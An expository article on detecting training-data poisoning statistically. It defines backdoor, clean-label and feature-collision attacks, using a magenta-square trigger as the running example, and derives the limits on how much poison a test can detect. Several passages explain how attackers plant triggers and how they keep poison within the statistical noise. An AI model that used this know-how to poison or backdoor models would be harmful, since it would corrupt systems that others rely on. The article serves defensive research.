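# Statistical detection of training-data poisoning and what it can guarantee

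## What is data poisoning, and what counts as detecting it?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a dataset so that a model trained on it misbehaves. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known case to 2006, an attack on a program that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. Researchers have since built attacks on spam filters, image classifiers, language models and models trained on medical and financial records. A defender with an untouched copy of the data can check for tampering by comparing the two copies file by file. Usually no such copy exists, so the defender has to look for evidence of tampering in the statistics of the data.

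Most work on detection concerns supervised learning, which starts from a labelled training set. This is a list of inputs, each paired with the answer that the model should learn to give. For example, the set might contain 10,000 photographs of aircraft with labels such as "airliner", "fighter jet" and "helicopter". A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. An attacker with access to the collection could pick 100 photographs of fighter jets, paste a small magenta square into each, and change their labels to "airliner". *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) uses the same square and false label to illustrate an attack on ImageNet, a large public image collection.

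The poison rate, the fraction of training items that are poisoned, is 1% here. In the 100 altered pictures, the square is the only feature that reliably goes with the label "airliner", so the easiest way for the model to fit them is to learn the shortcut of answering "airliner" whenever a picture contains a magenta square. Once the model is in use, it labels a real fighter jet with a magenta square on its side "airliner".

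### Kinds of attack

In an availability attack, the attacker wants only to make the model worse. An attacker might give random labels to thousands of pictures in the aircraft collection, and the model would then do badly on everything. In an early attack on spam filters, the attacker filled messages labelled as spam with words from ordinary correspondence, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. NIST notes that plain label flipping may require changing a large share of the data, and that availability attacks usually show up in routine measures such as accuracy. They are the easiest kind of poisoning to notice, though often only after they have done damage.

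A targeted attack changes the model's answer on one chosen input, or a handful of them, and leaves its other answers unchanged. For example, the attacker might want the model to label one particular photograph of a jet as "airliner". The attacker doesn't have to add anything to that photograph later, and the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

The magenta square example is a backdoor attack, in which the hidden behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger, here the square. The attacker must therefore alter both the training data, to plant the association, and later inputs, to set off the behaviour. On ordinary pictures the poisoned model may be as accurate as a clean one, so researchers also measure the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs containing the trigger that receive the attacker's chosen label. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised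 Learning* (2026) argues for this practice.

Attacks with different goals can be clean-label attacks, in which every altered item still carries a label that a human would accept. A fighter jet labelled "airliner" fails that condition, and a careful reviewer could catch it. In *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022), human reviewers beat the existing automated methods by a large margin on poison that involved changed labels.

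Feature collision, a technique for clean-label targeted attacks that Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe in detail, shows how an attacker can do without false labels. A neural network first turns a picture x into a list of numbers, its features f(x), and classifies on the basis of those. The attacker starts from a genuine airliner picture x_b, has a target photograph x_t of the jet in mind, and looks for the picture x that minimises

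‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖² + β‖x − x_b‖².

The first term pulls the features of x towards those of the jet, the second keeps the pixels of x close to those of the airliner, and β sets the balance between them. A person looking at the result sees a correctly labelled airliner. After training on enough such pictures, the model tends to classify the whole region of feature space around the jet as "airliner", including the jet's own photograph.

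Backdoor attacks can also be clean-label. NIST reports that these typically need more poisoned items than backdoor attacks with false labels, but considers them more realistic because many attackers don't control the labels. For instance, someone who submits a malicious program to a shared security database can choose the file, but antivirus software supplies the label.

### Testing a dataset

A statistical test for poisoning starts from the default assumption that the dataset is clean, called the null hypothesis. The alternative hypothesis is that the dataset contains poison.

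Suppose 0.5% of ordinary aircraft photographs contain a magenta patch, such as a painted tail or a lens flare. A clean set of 10,000 photographs will then have about 50 with a patch, give or take 7. A defender checks a suspect set of the same size and finds 60. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, assuming the null hypothesis is true. Here the null hypothesis is that the set is clean, so the p-value is the probability that a clean set has 60 or more photographs with a patch, which is about 0.09. This is not the probability that the set is clean, which also depends on how common poisoning is.

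To turn p-values into decisions, the defender fixes a threshold, say 0.05, and flags every dataset whose p-value is at or below it. Here that means flagging any dataset with 63 or more patches. The false positive rate is the share of clean datasets that the test wrongly flags, and the threshold keeps it to at most 5%. The false negative rate is the share of poisoned datasets that the test misses, and it depends on the attack. If the attacker adds 100 squares, the patch count is near 150 and the test almost never misses the poisoning. If the attacker adds only 10, the count averages about 60 and the test misses roughly 65% of the poisoned datasets.

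Neither the false positive rate nor the false negative rate means much without the other. A rule that flags every dataset has a false negative rate of zero but a false positive rate of 100%. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) complain that the designers of almost all published defences test them only on backdoored models and do not report how often they flag clean ones. This omission matters most when poisoning is rare. If 10 datasets in 1,000 are poisoned, a test that catches all 10 at a false positive rate of 5% will also flag about 50 clean ones, so about five in six flagged datasets will be clean.

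The patch count is also weak because the defender had to know what to count. An attacker who learned of the count would switch to a yellow ring.

### Three detection tasks

Counting patches is a dataset-level test. It decides whether the collection contains any poison, but not which pictures are poisoned. A defender who wants to remove the bad pictures and train on the rest needs an item-level filter, which decides whether each item is poisoned. *De-Pois* (2021) addresses this problem for a defender who also has a small amount of trusted clean data. A defender who downloads a trained model without its training data needs a model-level test, which uses the model, and perhaps some clean data, to decide whether the training data contained poison.

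*Pick your Poison* (2023) presents the model-level task as a game. A referee trains one model on clean images and another on a set that includes a few poisoned images, picks one of the models by tossing a fair coin, and gives it to the defender along with some trusted, correctly labelled images. The defender guesses whether the model was trained on the poisoned set. Random guessing is right half the time on average, and detection means doing reliably better than that.

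The literature often uses the word "detection" for all three tasks, but a good item-level filter can be useless as a dataset-level test. Suppose a filter catches 90% of poisoned pictures and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In a clean collection of 10,000, it flags about 500 pictures, with a normal variation of about 22 either way. If an attacker alters 10 pictures, the filter catches 9 of them, but the total rises by only about 9, which is well within that variation. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) retells a story the statistician John Tukey used to illustrate the underlying point. A young psychologist is proud of 11 significant results at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that she ran 250 tests and should have expected 12.5 by chance alone.

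Donoho and Jin (2015) simulated a million measurements in their review *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*. In the clean version, every measurement came from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the contaminated version, one measurement in a thousand came from the same curve with its mean moved to 2. Their test looks for a surplus of high values across many cut-offs, and over 100 repetitions its results for clean and contaminated data were well separated.

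Counting the values above a single cut-off shows how a defender can be confident that a sample is contaminated and still have no good way to clean it. A clean sample should have about 1,350 values above 3, give or take 37. The contaminated sample should have about 1,508, which is more than four standard deviations too many and strong evidence that something is wrong. But nearly nine in ten of the values above 3 are unshifted, and about 840 of the 1,000 shifted values lie below the cut-off. Raising the cut-off to 4 doesn't make it a good filter, because about 32 unshifted values remain above it alongside 23 shifted ones.

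A defender who holds the dataset and knows the training procedure can train the model and apply any model-level test to it. So, as Pichler and colleagues point out, having the dataset can never make detection harder than having only the model. The model, however, does not preserve all the information in the dataset. Ten magenta squares might be too few for the model to learn anything from, and a test of the model would then have little chance of detecting them. When a model-level test does raise an alarm, it does not identify the pictures responsible.

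### Distance, independence and exchangeability

Poison is easier to detect the more it differs from clean data. The usual measure of this difference is total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap.

Suppose one coin is fair and another is bent so that it lands heads 60% of the time. For a single toss, the largest difference in probability is 0.6 − 0.5, so the distance between the coins is 0.1. If someone picks one of the coins at random and tosses it once, the best strategy for identifying it is to guess "bent" on heads and "fair" on tails, which is wrong 45% of the time. In general, the lowest possible error rate when guessing between two equally likely sources is one half minus half the distance. More tosses lower the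 error rate because the distance between whole sequences grows. For 100 tosses, the distance is about 0.69 and the error rate is about 16%.

The same measure applies to pictures. The clean distribution describes unaltered items, and the poison distribution describes the items the attacker inserts. Every poisoned aircraft picture has a magenta patch, compared with 0.5% of clean ones, so the distance between the two distributions is at least 0.995. Anyone who thinks to check for magenta can easily distinguish individual items with such crude poison from clean ones.

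The coin calculation also relied on the tosses being independent and identically distributed. Identically distributed means that every toss has the same probabilities, and independent means that the results of some tosses give no information about the others. Many detection methods require only exchangeability, a weaker condition under which reordering the items does not change their joint distribution.

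Data can be exchangeable without being independent. A bag holds two bent coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random, without revealing which, and tosses it twice. The tosses are exchangeable because their order doesn't affect the probability, so heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads both have probability 0.09. They are not independent, because a first head raises the chance of heads on the second toss from 50% to 82%, since the coin is now probably the one that usually lands heads. Photographs from one unknown airport are much like these tosses, since each gives information about the light and the fleet in the others, whatever their order.

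A poisoned collection can still be exchangeable if the attacker scatters the altered pictures through it at random, and then no test of its order will expose the poisoning. The defender can instead compare the suspect items with a reference set, which is data the defender trusts to be clean. If both groups come from the same source, they should be exchangeable when combined, and the defender can test for evidence that they are not.

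### The puzzle

Pichler and colleagues proved that a universal detector, a test meant to work against every attack without knowing which one is in use, cannot exist unless the data has very few possible values. A year later, Esfandiari and colleagues claimed to prove that if an attack effectively poisons a dataset, a test can detect it. These results appear to conflict, so if both proofs are sound, the two groups must mean different things by an attack or by detecting one.

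## How is a poisoned dataset defined mathematically?

Whether a test can detect an attack depends on how an attack is defined. Definitions differ mainly in what the attacker knows about the clean data and in who chooses which items change.

### The mixture model

The simplest definition treats a poisoned dataset as a blend of two sources. Each item in the training set is an independent draw from the poisoned distribution

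P1 = (1 − γ)P0 + γPb,

where P0 is the clean distribution, Pb the poison distribution and γ the poison rate. With probability 1 − γ an item comes from the clean source, and with probability γ it comes from the attacker's. The attacker picks Pb freely, perhaps knowing P0 and the defender's algorithm, but has no further say once the draws begin. Statisticians call this Huber contamination, after Peter Huber, who introduced it in 1964 while studying how to estimate the centre of a bell curve when some of the measurements are bad.

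An item here is a picture with its label. For the magenta-square attack, Pb describes pictures of fighter jets that have a magenta square added and are labeled "airliner". In a collection of 10,000 pictures with γ = 1%, the number of such pictures averages 100 and typically varies by about 10 either way.

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) uses the mixture to describe attacks that alter existing items. The attacker selects each clean item with the same probability γ, shifts each selected input by a fixed amount (the trigger), and sets its label to the target label. Because selection does not depend on what an item contains, the unaltered items are still a fair sample from P0, and the formula holds exactly.

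The formula no longer holds at the same γ if the attacker selects items by their content. Suppose a fifth of the 10,000 photographs show fighter jets, and the attacker alters 100 of those. The number of genuine jets falls from 2,000 to 1,900, a drop of 5%. A mixture with γ = 1% can't produce that drop, because it keeps at least 99% of the clean probability of every kind of picture. The smallest γ that fits is 5%, and four fifths of the "poison" then consists of ordinary photographs of other aircraft. So γ need not be the fraction of items the attacker altered, and in general the same P1 can be split into clean and poisoned parts in several ways.

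*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) describes a looser definition that avoids this problem. It allows any P1 whose total variation distance from P0 is at most γ, so the attacker can lower the probability of chosen kinds of item as well as raise it. Altering the 100 jets moves the distribution by 0.01. An attacker could also remove every ordinary photograph with a magenta patch, 0.5% of the collection, which moves the distribution by only 0.005. No mixture with γ below 1 can do that, because it always keeps some of every kind of item the clean source produces.

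Both definitions assume independent draws, so the attacker can't coordinate the poisoned items with one another. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) defines a somewhat stronger attacker, who chooses all γN poisoned items together in advance. This attacker could, for instance, put exactly 50 squares on the left of a picture and 50 on the right. An attacker who must commit before the clean sample is drawn is called oblivious.

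### Attackers who see the sample

In the strong contamination model, the clean sample comes first. Nature draws N items X₁, …, X_N from P0. The attacker inspects all of them, then replaces up to γN with anything at all. The defender receives a list X̃₁, …, X̃_N that satisfies

(number of positions i where X̃ᵢ ≠ Xᵢ) ≤ γN,

and doesn't know which positions changed. There is no longer a Pb in the definition. The replacements can depend on the clean items, so the N items that reach the defender need not be independent.

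In the aircraft collection, an attacker who can see the 50 or so ordinary photographs with a magenta patch can replace exactly those with poisoned jets, so the number of patched photographs stays the same. Under the mixture model with γ = 0.5%, nearly all the ordinary patched photographs would remain, and the count would average about 100.

In papers on this subject, an "adaptive" attacker is one who sees the sample. In work on defences, the word more often means an attacker who knows the test but may never have seen the data.

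### Malicious and nasty noise

Learning theorists arrived at similar definitions while asking how well a program can learn a rule when some of its examples are bad. In their setting, a clean example is a pair (x, c(x)), where c is the rule to be learned. The program succeeds if, with high probability, it outputs a rule that disagrees with c on at most a small fraction of new clean inputs.

Leslie Valiant introduced malicious noise in 1985, and Michael Kearns and Ming Li analysed it in 1993. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) restates it as a step-by-step process. Examples are drawn one at a time, and after each draw, independently with probability γ, the attacker can replace that example with any labelled example, knowing the earlier examples but not the later ones. In nasty noise, which Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz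 defined in 2002, the attacker sees the whole sample of N examples and chooses which to replace. The number replaced must follow a binomial distribution with N trials and probability γ. Apart from this random number of replacements, nasty noise is strong contamination applied to labelled examples.

The ability to choose which examples to corrupt matters most for rare items. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 photographs show a rare helicopter and γ is 1%. A nasty attacker can relabel all 50, so the learner sees a consistent set of false labels. Under malicious noise, coin flips determine which photographs the attacker can replace, and there is about a 60% chance that all 50 remain unchanged. The attacker can still insert around 100 pictures of the same helicopter with a false label, but the correctly labelled pictures remain in the dataset, and the conflicting labels reveal the attack.

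Because of this difference, the best error that a deterministic learner can guarantee for most classes of rules is γ/(1 − γ) under malicious noise but 2γ under nasty noise, or roughly 1% and 2% here. The gap can be much larger for learners that must also run fast. Blanc and colleagues prove that for any ratio r, there is a learning problem that a fast algorithm can solve under malicious noise at some rate, while no fast algorithm gets beyond 51% accuracy under nasty noise at 1/r of that rate. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and it applies to learning from one known distribution of inputs. If the algorithm has to work for every distribution, the large gap disappears, because any fast learner that tolerates malicious noise can be converted into one that tolerates nasty noise at the same rate, with its error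 rising by little more than γ.

The error on fresh clean inputs says little about backdoors, however, because those inputs hardly ever contain the trigger.

### Does it help the attacker to see the data?

Against some procedures, an attacker who sees the data before corrupting it has more power than one who doesn't. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program that tosses a fair coin many times and accepts if the number of heads is divisible by 100. If there are 10,000 tosses, an attacker who may corrupt 1% of them can change up to 100. An oblivious attacker, who can't see the tosses, can only change the coin's bias, which leaves the chance of acceptance near 1 in 100. An attacker who sees the tosses can count the heads and flip at most 50 coins to reach a multiple of 100, so the program always accepts.

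The defender can remedy this by collecting a much larger sample, which the attacker then corrupts, and running the program on 10,000 tosses picked from it at random. The random selection undoes the attacker's careful adjustment. The 2021 paper proved that this subsampling works for any algorithm when the attacker can only add items, and that algorithms which use the data only through estimated averages don't need it.

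Blanc and Valiant extended the result to every standard type of corruption. If an algorithm uses n items, it's enough to collect a sample of size proportional to

n⁴(ln q)²/ε⁴

and subsample n of them. Here q is the largest number of values into which the attacker may turn any one item, and ε is the largest difference in outcome probabilities that the defender will accept between the two kinds of attacker. This is equivalence only in a theorist's sense. For n = 10,000 the factor n⁴ alone is 10¹⁶, more items than any image collection holds. The bound may be far from tight, but some increase is unavoidable.

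The paper's example of an unavoidable increase in sample size is estimating how many different values a source produces when all are equally likely. The estimate relies on how often values repeat in the sample. With a million possible values, a sample on the order of a thousand is enough against an oblivious attacker who deletes items, ignoring constants and logarithms. An attacker who sees the sample can delete the repeats, and the defender then needs a sample on the order of a million.

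Canonne and colleagues found a gap between oblivious attackers and attackers who see the sample in a more familiar problem. A defender has points from a bell-shaped distribution in d dimensions and must decide whether its centre is at zero or at least a distance α away, while an attacker corrupts a fraction γ of the points. Again ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of points needed against an attacker who sees the sample is the larger of √d/α² and dγ²/α⁴. Against an oblivious attacker, the number is only dγ³/α⁴ when d is very large compared with 1/α and 1/γ. At γ = 1%, that is a hundred times fewer points. The gap remains even if the attacker who sees the sample can only add points.

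Canonne and colleagues point out that keeping training data secret could be a partial defence. But the test that needs fewer data points relies on a computationally inefficient filtering step, and they give strong evidence that every fast test needs the larger number, even under Huber contamination. If they are right, secrecy would not help a defender with ordinary computing power in this problem.

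The equivalence can also fail outright when items have unlimited possible values, since the required sample size grows with q. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) prove this for a family of distributions taken from earlier work, though they call the problem somewhat contrived. A learner can estimate any member of the family despite an oblivious attacker who adds items, but no amount of data is enough if the attacker sees the sample before adding them.

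These results all concern tasks that the defender carries out despite corruption, such as learning a rule or locating a centre. They don't transfer directly to testing for the corruption itself. The equivalence theorems compare the worst that each attacker can do within a budget, but an attacker with a budget of 1% can always choose to change nothing. A test for poison therefore needs an extra condition that rules out attacks that do little or nothing.

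### A trigger attack as a sequence of random steps

Esfandiari and colleagues start their definition from the attacker's procedure. They treat the dataset as a single random object, a sequence of N labelled items ⟨(X₁, Y₁), …, (X_N, Y_N)⟩. The sequence must be exchangeable, but the items need not be independent, which is a weaker assumption about the clean data than in the definitions above.

The attacker's actions are Markov kernels, which map each input to a probability distribution over outputs. For example, pasting the square at a random position is a Markov kernel, because one photograph can lead to many different results, each with its own probability. An ordinary function, such as pasting the square in the top left corner, is the special case in which each input leads to one result with probability 1.

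A trigger attack has three steps. Writing Z for the set of all possible labelled items, they are

Zᴺ → Zᵏ × Zᴺ⁻ᵏ → Zᵏ × Zᴺ⁻ᵏ → Zᴺ.

The first arrow splits the dataset into k items to poison and N − k to leave alone. The second applies a kernel t to each of the k items and leaves the rest unchanged. The kernel has two parts, t₀ for the new input and t₁ for the new label, and both may depend on the old input and label. The third arrow recombines the two groups.

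For the aircraft collection, N is 10,000 and k is 100. The split picks 100 fighter jet pictures at random, t₀ pastes a magenta square at a random position in each, and t₁ returns "airliner" whatever the old label was. The altered pictures then go back among the other 9,900.

The split can depend on the entire dataset, so the attacker can choose targets as freely as in nasty noise. Esfandiari and colleagues also put no limit on the attacker's computing power. The alterations are more restricted than in nasty noise, because t acts on each chosen item separately. Esfandiari and colleagues count Witches' Brew, an attack that uses optimisation to decide which pixels to change and by how much, as an example of their definition. Read literally, however, the formula does not allow changes that an attacker works out for all k pictures together.

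The paper acknowledges several limits to its definition. The set of possible labels must be finite, which rules out models that predict a number or a time series. The definition also doesn't directly cover attacks in which the planted label differs from the one the attacker wants the model to give, and the framework would wrongly count these attacks as ineffective.

The most important exclusion is attacks that only add items. Esfandiari and colleagues consider alteration the more convincing threat because a dataset that suddenly grew would look suspicious. This reason is weak for datasets scraped from the web, which grow all the time. Other researchers, though, treat attacks that add items as central. Blanc, Lange and colleagues remark in a 2021 paper that "data poisoning" is the common name for an attacker who sees a sample and adds items to it.

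### Tampering, distribution and effect

Strong contamination, malicious and nasty noise, and the trigger attack all define poisoning by what somebody did to the data, while the mixture model defines it by the resulting distribution. A third approach uses the trained model's behavior. Wang and colleagues count a backdoor attack as successful if the poisoned model does about as well as a clean model on clean inputs and gives the attacker's label on inputs with the trigger. Formally, as the training set grows, the poisoned model's error on each of these two tasks must stay within a constant multiple of the clean model's error on clean inputs.

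These definitions can classify the same dataset differently. Suppose someone pastes magenta squares on 100 photographs chosen at random and leaves the labels unchanged. This meets the formal definition of a trigger attack, with a t₁ that returns the original label. It also raises the share of pictures with a magenta patch from 0.5% to about 1.5%, a change in the distribution that a good test would flag. But the squares appear on airliners, jets and helicopters in their usual proportions, so they don't help a model predict the label. The model still classifies a fighter jet with a square on it as a fighter jet, so the dataset isn't poisoned if poisoning is defined by its effect on the model.

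Tampering can also leave the distribution unchanged. If someone swaps 100 photographs for 100 fresh ones from the same source, P1 equals P0 and no statistical test can detect the swap better than chance. A model can also acquire a backdoor that nobody planted. If most of the ordinary aircraft with magenta tails in a clean dataset belonged to one airline, a model trained on it might learn to answer "airliner" whenever that colour appears.

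An effective trigger tends to change the distribution of inputs measurably. Wang and colleagues show that, among triggers of a given size, the most effective one shifts inputs in the direction in which clean data thin out fastest. They also show that an arbitrarily small trigger can work if the clean inputs fill only a thin slice of the space of possible inputs. Suppose the top left pixel of every clean picture were perfectly black. A trigger that lightened this pixel imperceptibly would move every poisoned picture off the slice, and the distance between P0 and Pb would be 1, the largest possible.

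## How much poison is needed before a test can see it?

Detection is easiest for a tester who knows the clean distribution P0, the poison distribution Pb and the poison rate γ, and only has to decide whether the dataset came from P0 or from the mixture P1. Real defenders know much less, so they can't do better than this tester. Any limit on how well this tester can do therefore applies to every tester who faces the same mixture.

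### The best possible test

The tester compares how probable the data are under the two explanations. Items in the mixture model are independent, so the comparison is a product with one factor for each item xᵢ:

Λ = ∏ᵢ (1 − γ + γ·Pb(xᵢ)/P0(xᵢ)).

This is the likelihood ratio, Λ. Items more typical of poison than of clean data raise it, and the others lower it. The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) states that if a test flags the dataset when Λ reaches a chosen threshold, no other test with the same or a lower false positive rate has a lower false negative rate.

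Suppose the tester of the aircraft collection records only whether each photograph has a magenta patch. All poisoned photographs have one, compared with 0.5% of clean photographs, so a patch is 200 times as common in the poison. With γ = 1%, each patched photograph multiplies Λ by 0.99 + 0.01 × 200 = 2.99, and each unpatched one multiplies it by 0.99. In a collection of 10,000, the product reaches 1 when 91 or more photographs have a patch. The best test therefore counts patches and flags the collection if there are at least 91, and both of its error rates are around one in ten million. With γ = 0.1%, or about 10 added patches, the threshold drops to 55 and the test is wrong about a quarter of the time.

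The smallest possible error follows from a short calculation. Any test amounts to a set A of datasets that it flags. Write P0^N for the distribution of N independent draws from P0, and P1^N likewise. The false positive rate is P0^N(A), the false negative rate is 1 − P1^N(A), and their average is

½P0^N(A) + ½(1 − P1^N(A)) = ½ − ½(P1^N(A) − P0^N(A)).

The difference in the last bracket is largest when A contains exactly the datasets with Λ ≥ 1, and its largest value is by definition the total variation distance. The smallest average error is therefore

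½(1 − TV(P0^N, P1^N)).

This is the rule for the two coins, applied to a whole dataset instead of a single toss.

### A limit from single items

The distance between distributions of whole datasets is hard to calculate. Pichler and colleagues replace it with the distance between single items, in two steps. Since P1 differs from P0 only in the fraction γ that comes from the attacker, TV(P0, P1) = γ·TV(P0, Pb). And if someone turns a clean dataset into a poisoned one by swapping the source of one item at a time, each swap changes the probability of any event by at most TV(P0, P1), so N swaps change it by at most N times as much. Together these give

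average error ≥ ½ − (γN/2)·TV(P0, Pb).

Here k = γN is the expected number of poisoned items. If k is 100 and the distance between P0 and Pb is 0.001, every test has an average error of at least 45%. Reducing the average error to 5% with the same k requires a distance of at least 0.009.

Pichler and colleagues use the bound to show that a definition of poisoning must require more than Pb ≠ P0. In their example, clean items are whole numbers from 0 to some large m, all equally likely, and poisoned items are drawn the same way except that they never include 0. With a million possible values, the distance is one in a million, and every test still has an average error of at least 49.5% when an attacker contributes about 10,000 items.

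Once γN·TV(P0, Pb) exceeds 1, the right-hand side is negative and the bound rules nothing out. For the magenta squares, where the distance is at least 0.995, this happens by the time the expected number of poisoned items reaches two. Detection may still be impossible beyond that point, because the second step counts the full single-item distance for every item, which can greatly overstate the tester's ability to detect poison. The distance between the fair and bent coins was 0.1 for one toss and 0.69 for 100 tosses, whereas multiplying 0.1 by the number of tosses would give 10. How much poison a test needs depends on whether the poison overlaps with clean data.

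### Poison that never looks like clean data

Suppose again that the top left pixel of every clean picture is perfectly black and that the trigger lightens it. The best test flags any dataset containing a picture with a lighter pixel. It never flags a clean dataset, and it misses a poisoned one only if the mixture happens to produce no poisoned pictures at all, which has probability

(1 − γ)^N ≈ e^(−k).

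This falls to 5% when k = ln 20, or about 3. An expected count of three poisoned items therefore gives a 95% chance of detection, whatever the size of the dataset. Detection is certain if the attacker always inserts at least one such item rather than leaving the number to chance.

The result depends on the clean data never having the feature. If one clean picture in 10,000 has a lighter pixel, perhaps because of a scanning fault, a clean set of a million contains about 100 such pictures, give or take 10. The tester must now look for a surplus, and getting both error rates down to 5% takes about 36 poisoned pictures instead of 3.

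### Poison that overlaps with clean data

For an example with large overlap, suppose an attacker adds photographs that are all brighter than the median clean photograph but otherwise ordinary. The density of Pb is then twice that of P0 above the median brightness and zero below it, so the total variation distance between them is 0.5.

In a clean dataset of 1,000,000 photographs, the number in the brighter half averages 500,000, with a standard deviation of 500. A poisoned photograph always falls in that half, while a clean one has an even chance, so k poisoned photographs raise the average by k/2. The likelihood ratio depends on the data only through this count, so no test can do better than one based on the count.

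A false positive rate of 5% requires a threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the clean average, at about 500,822. A false negative rate of 5% requires the poisoned average to be another 1.645 standard deviations above that threshold, so k/2 is about 1,645 and k is about 3,290, or about 0.33% of the dataset. With k = 250, the poison moves the average by only 125, a quarter of a standard deviation, and the best test has an average error of 45%. Yet γN·TV(P0, Pb) is 125 in this case, far too large for the bound from single items to rule anything out.

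| Expected poisoned items in 1,000,000 | Best average error, no overlap | Best average error, poison in the brighter half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 50% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 50% |
| 250 | practically 0 | 45% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 31% |
| 3,290 | practically 0 | 5% |

The general rule uses the chi-square divergence, which measures how far the ratio of poison to clean density strays from 1:

χ² = Σₓ (Pb(x) − P0(x))²/P0(x).

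A tester can give each item the score Pb(x)/P0(x) − 1 and add up the scores. Clean items have an average score of 0 and a variance of χ², so the total for a clean dataset has a standard deviation of √(Nχ²). Each poisoned item raises the expected total by χ². The total therefore moves by k√(χ²/N) standard deviations, and when it roughly follows a bell curve, error rates of 5% and 5% require

k ≈ 3.29·√(N/χ²).

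In the brightness example χ² is 1, and the formula again gives 3,290.

A matching limit comes from work on hidden messages. Bloch (2015), in *Covert Communication over Noisy Channels*, studied a sender who transmits over a noisy channel while a warden monitors it and tries to tell whether the sender is transmitting at all. Most of the warden's readings come from background noise, and a small fraction γ come from a second distribution, so the mathematics is that of the mixture model. For small γ, Bloch's formulas imply that the warden's two error rates add up to at least about

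1 − k√(χ²/(2N)).

With a million readings, χ² = 1 and k = 250, the bound puts the average error at 41% or more, and the true value is 45%. A sender who uses fewer than about √N signals can stay within the statistical noise. Researchers in steganography, the hiding of messages inside ordinary files, call a similar result the square root law. Bloch had to exclude signals that background noise could never produce, because the warden would keep a real chance of detecting them no matter how long the transmission was.

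Both regimes follow from the squared Hellinger distance, H²(P0, P1) = Σₓ (√P0(x) − √P1(x))². Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, use it because it is easy to calculate for many independent items. Detection is reliable when N·H² is large, and no test does much better than chance when N·H² is close to zero. If the poison never overlaps with clean data, H² is about γ, so N·H² is about k and the size of the dataset doesn't matter. If the poison does overlap and χ² is finite, H² is about γ²χ²/4 for small γ, so k has to grow like √(N/χ²) for reliable detection.

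In the brightness example, making the dataset 100 times larger raises the number of poisoned photographs needed for detection only tenfold, from 3,290 to 32,900, so the fraction needed falls to a tenth of what it was. An attack that needs a fixed fraction of the data therefore becomes easier to detect as the dataset grows, while one that needs only a fixed number of items, as may be the case for some language models, becomes harder to detect unless its items never look like clean ones.

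These figures hold only under the mixture model. As with the magenta patches, an attacker who can see the collection could keep the count unchanged by replacing only bright photographs.

### Rare and weak contamination

Brightness was a crude measurement with two outcomes. More often a tester can give each item a score, such as how unusual its features are, and poisoned items tend to score somewhat higher. The standard model gives clean items scores from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and poisoned items scores from the same curve with its mean moved to μ. The tester must decide between

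N(0, 1) and (1 − γ)·N(0, 1) + γ·N(μ, 1).

Cai and Wu trace the problem back to Roland Dobrushin's work on radar, in which at most one of many channels carried a signal. Yuri Ingster later found the exact limit for the version with normally distributed data, and Donoho and Jin based their 2004 test on it.

To state the limit, Donoho and Jin tie both the rarity and the strength of the contamination to the size of the dataset:

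γ = N^(−β), with β between ½ and 1, and μ = √(2r ln N), with r between 0 and 1.

A larger β means rarer poison, and a larger r means a bigger shift. These ranges cover the difficult cases. When β is above ½, fewer than √N items are poisoned, too few to move the overall average noticeably. When r is below 1, the shift is smaller than √(2 ln N), which is roughly the highest score in a clean dataset (about 5.3 for a million items), so a typical poisoned item doesn't stand out among the top scores.

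The detection boundary is

ρ*(β) = β − ½ for ½ < β ≤ ¾,
ρ*(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))² for ¾ < β < 1.

If r is above ρ*(β), both error rates of the best test go to zero as N grows. If r is below it, the sum of the error rates goes to 1 for every test, which is no better than guessing.

The first line follows from the rule for overlapping poison. For two bell curves with centers μ apart, χ² is e^(μ²) − 1, or about N^(2r) here. The rule then requires k to exceed about N^(½ − r). Since k is N^(1 − β), r must exceed β − ½.

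The second line is needed because χ² can count scores too high to appear in the dataset. Most of χ² comes from scores near 2μ, where poison is most over-represented relative to its clean background. When r is above ¼, 2μ lies beyond the highest score in a clean dataset, and hardly any poisoned items reach it either. The tester then has to rely on the few poisoned items that score near √(2 ln N). There are about N^(1 − β − (1 − √r)²) of these, and this number grows with N only if r exceeds (1 − √(1 − β))².

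### Higher criticism

The likelihood-ratio test needs exact values of γ and μ, and it can fail if the tester gets them wrong. Donoho and Jin's test, higher criticism, doesn't need either. It first turns each score into a p-value, the probability that a clean item would score at least as high, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest as p₍₁₎, …, p₍N₎. It then computes

HC = max over i of √N·(i/N − p₍ᵢ₎)/√(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)),

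usually over the smaller half of the p-values. In a clean dataset, about 1% of p-values should be below 0.01, about 2% below 0.02, and so on. The numerator compares the fraction found with the fraction expected, and the rest of the formula expresses the surplus in standard deviations. Tukey's original proposal used one cut-off, 0.05, at which the young psychologist's 11 significant results score −0.43. Higher criticism tries every cut-off and keeps the largest surplus.

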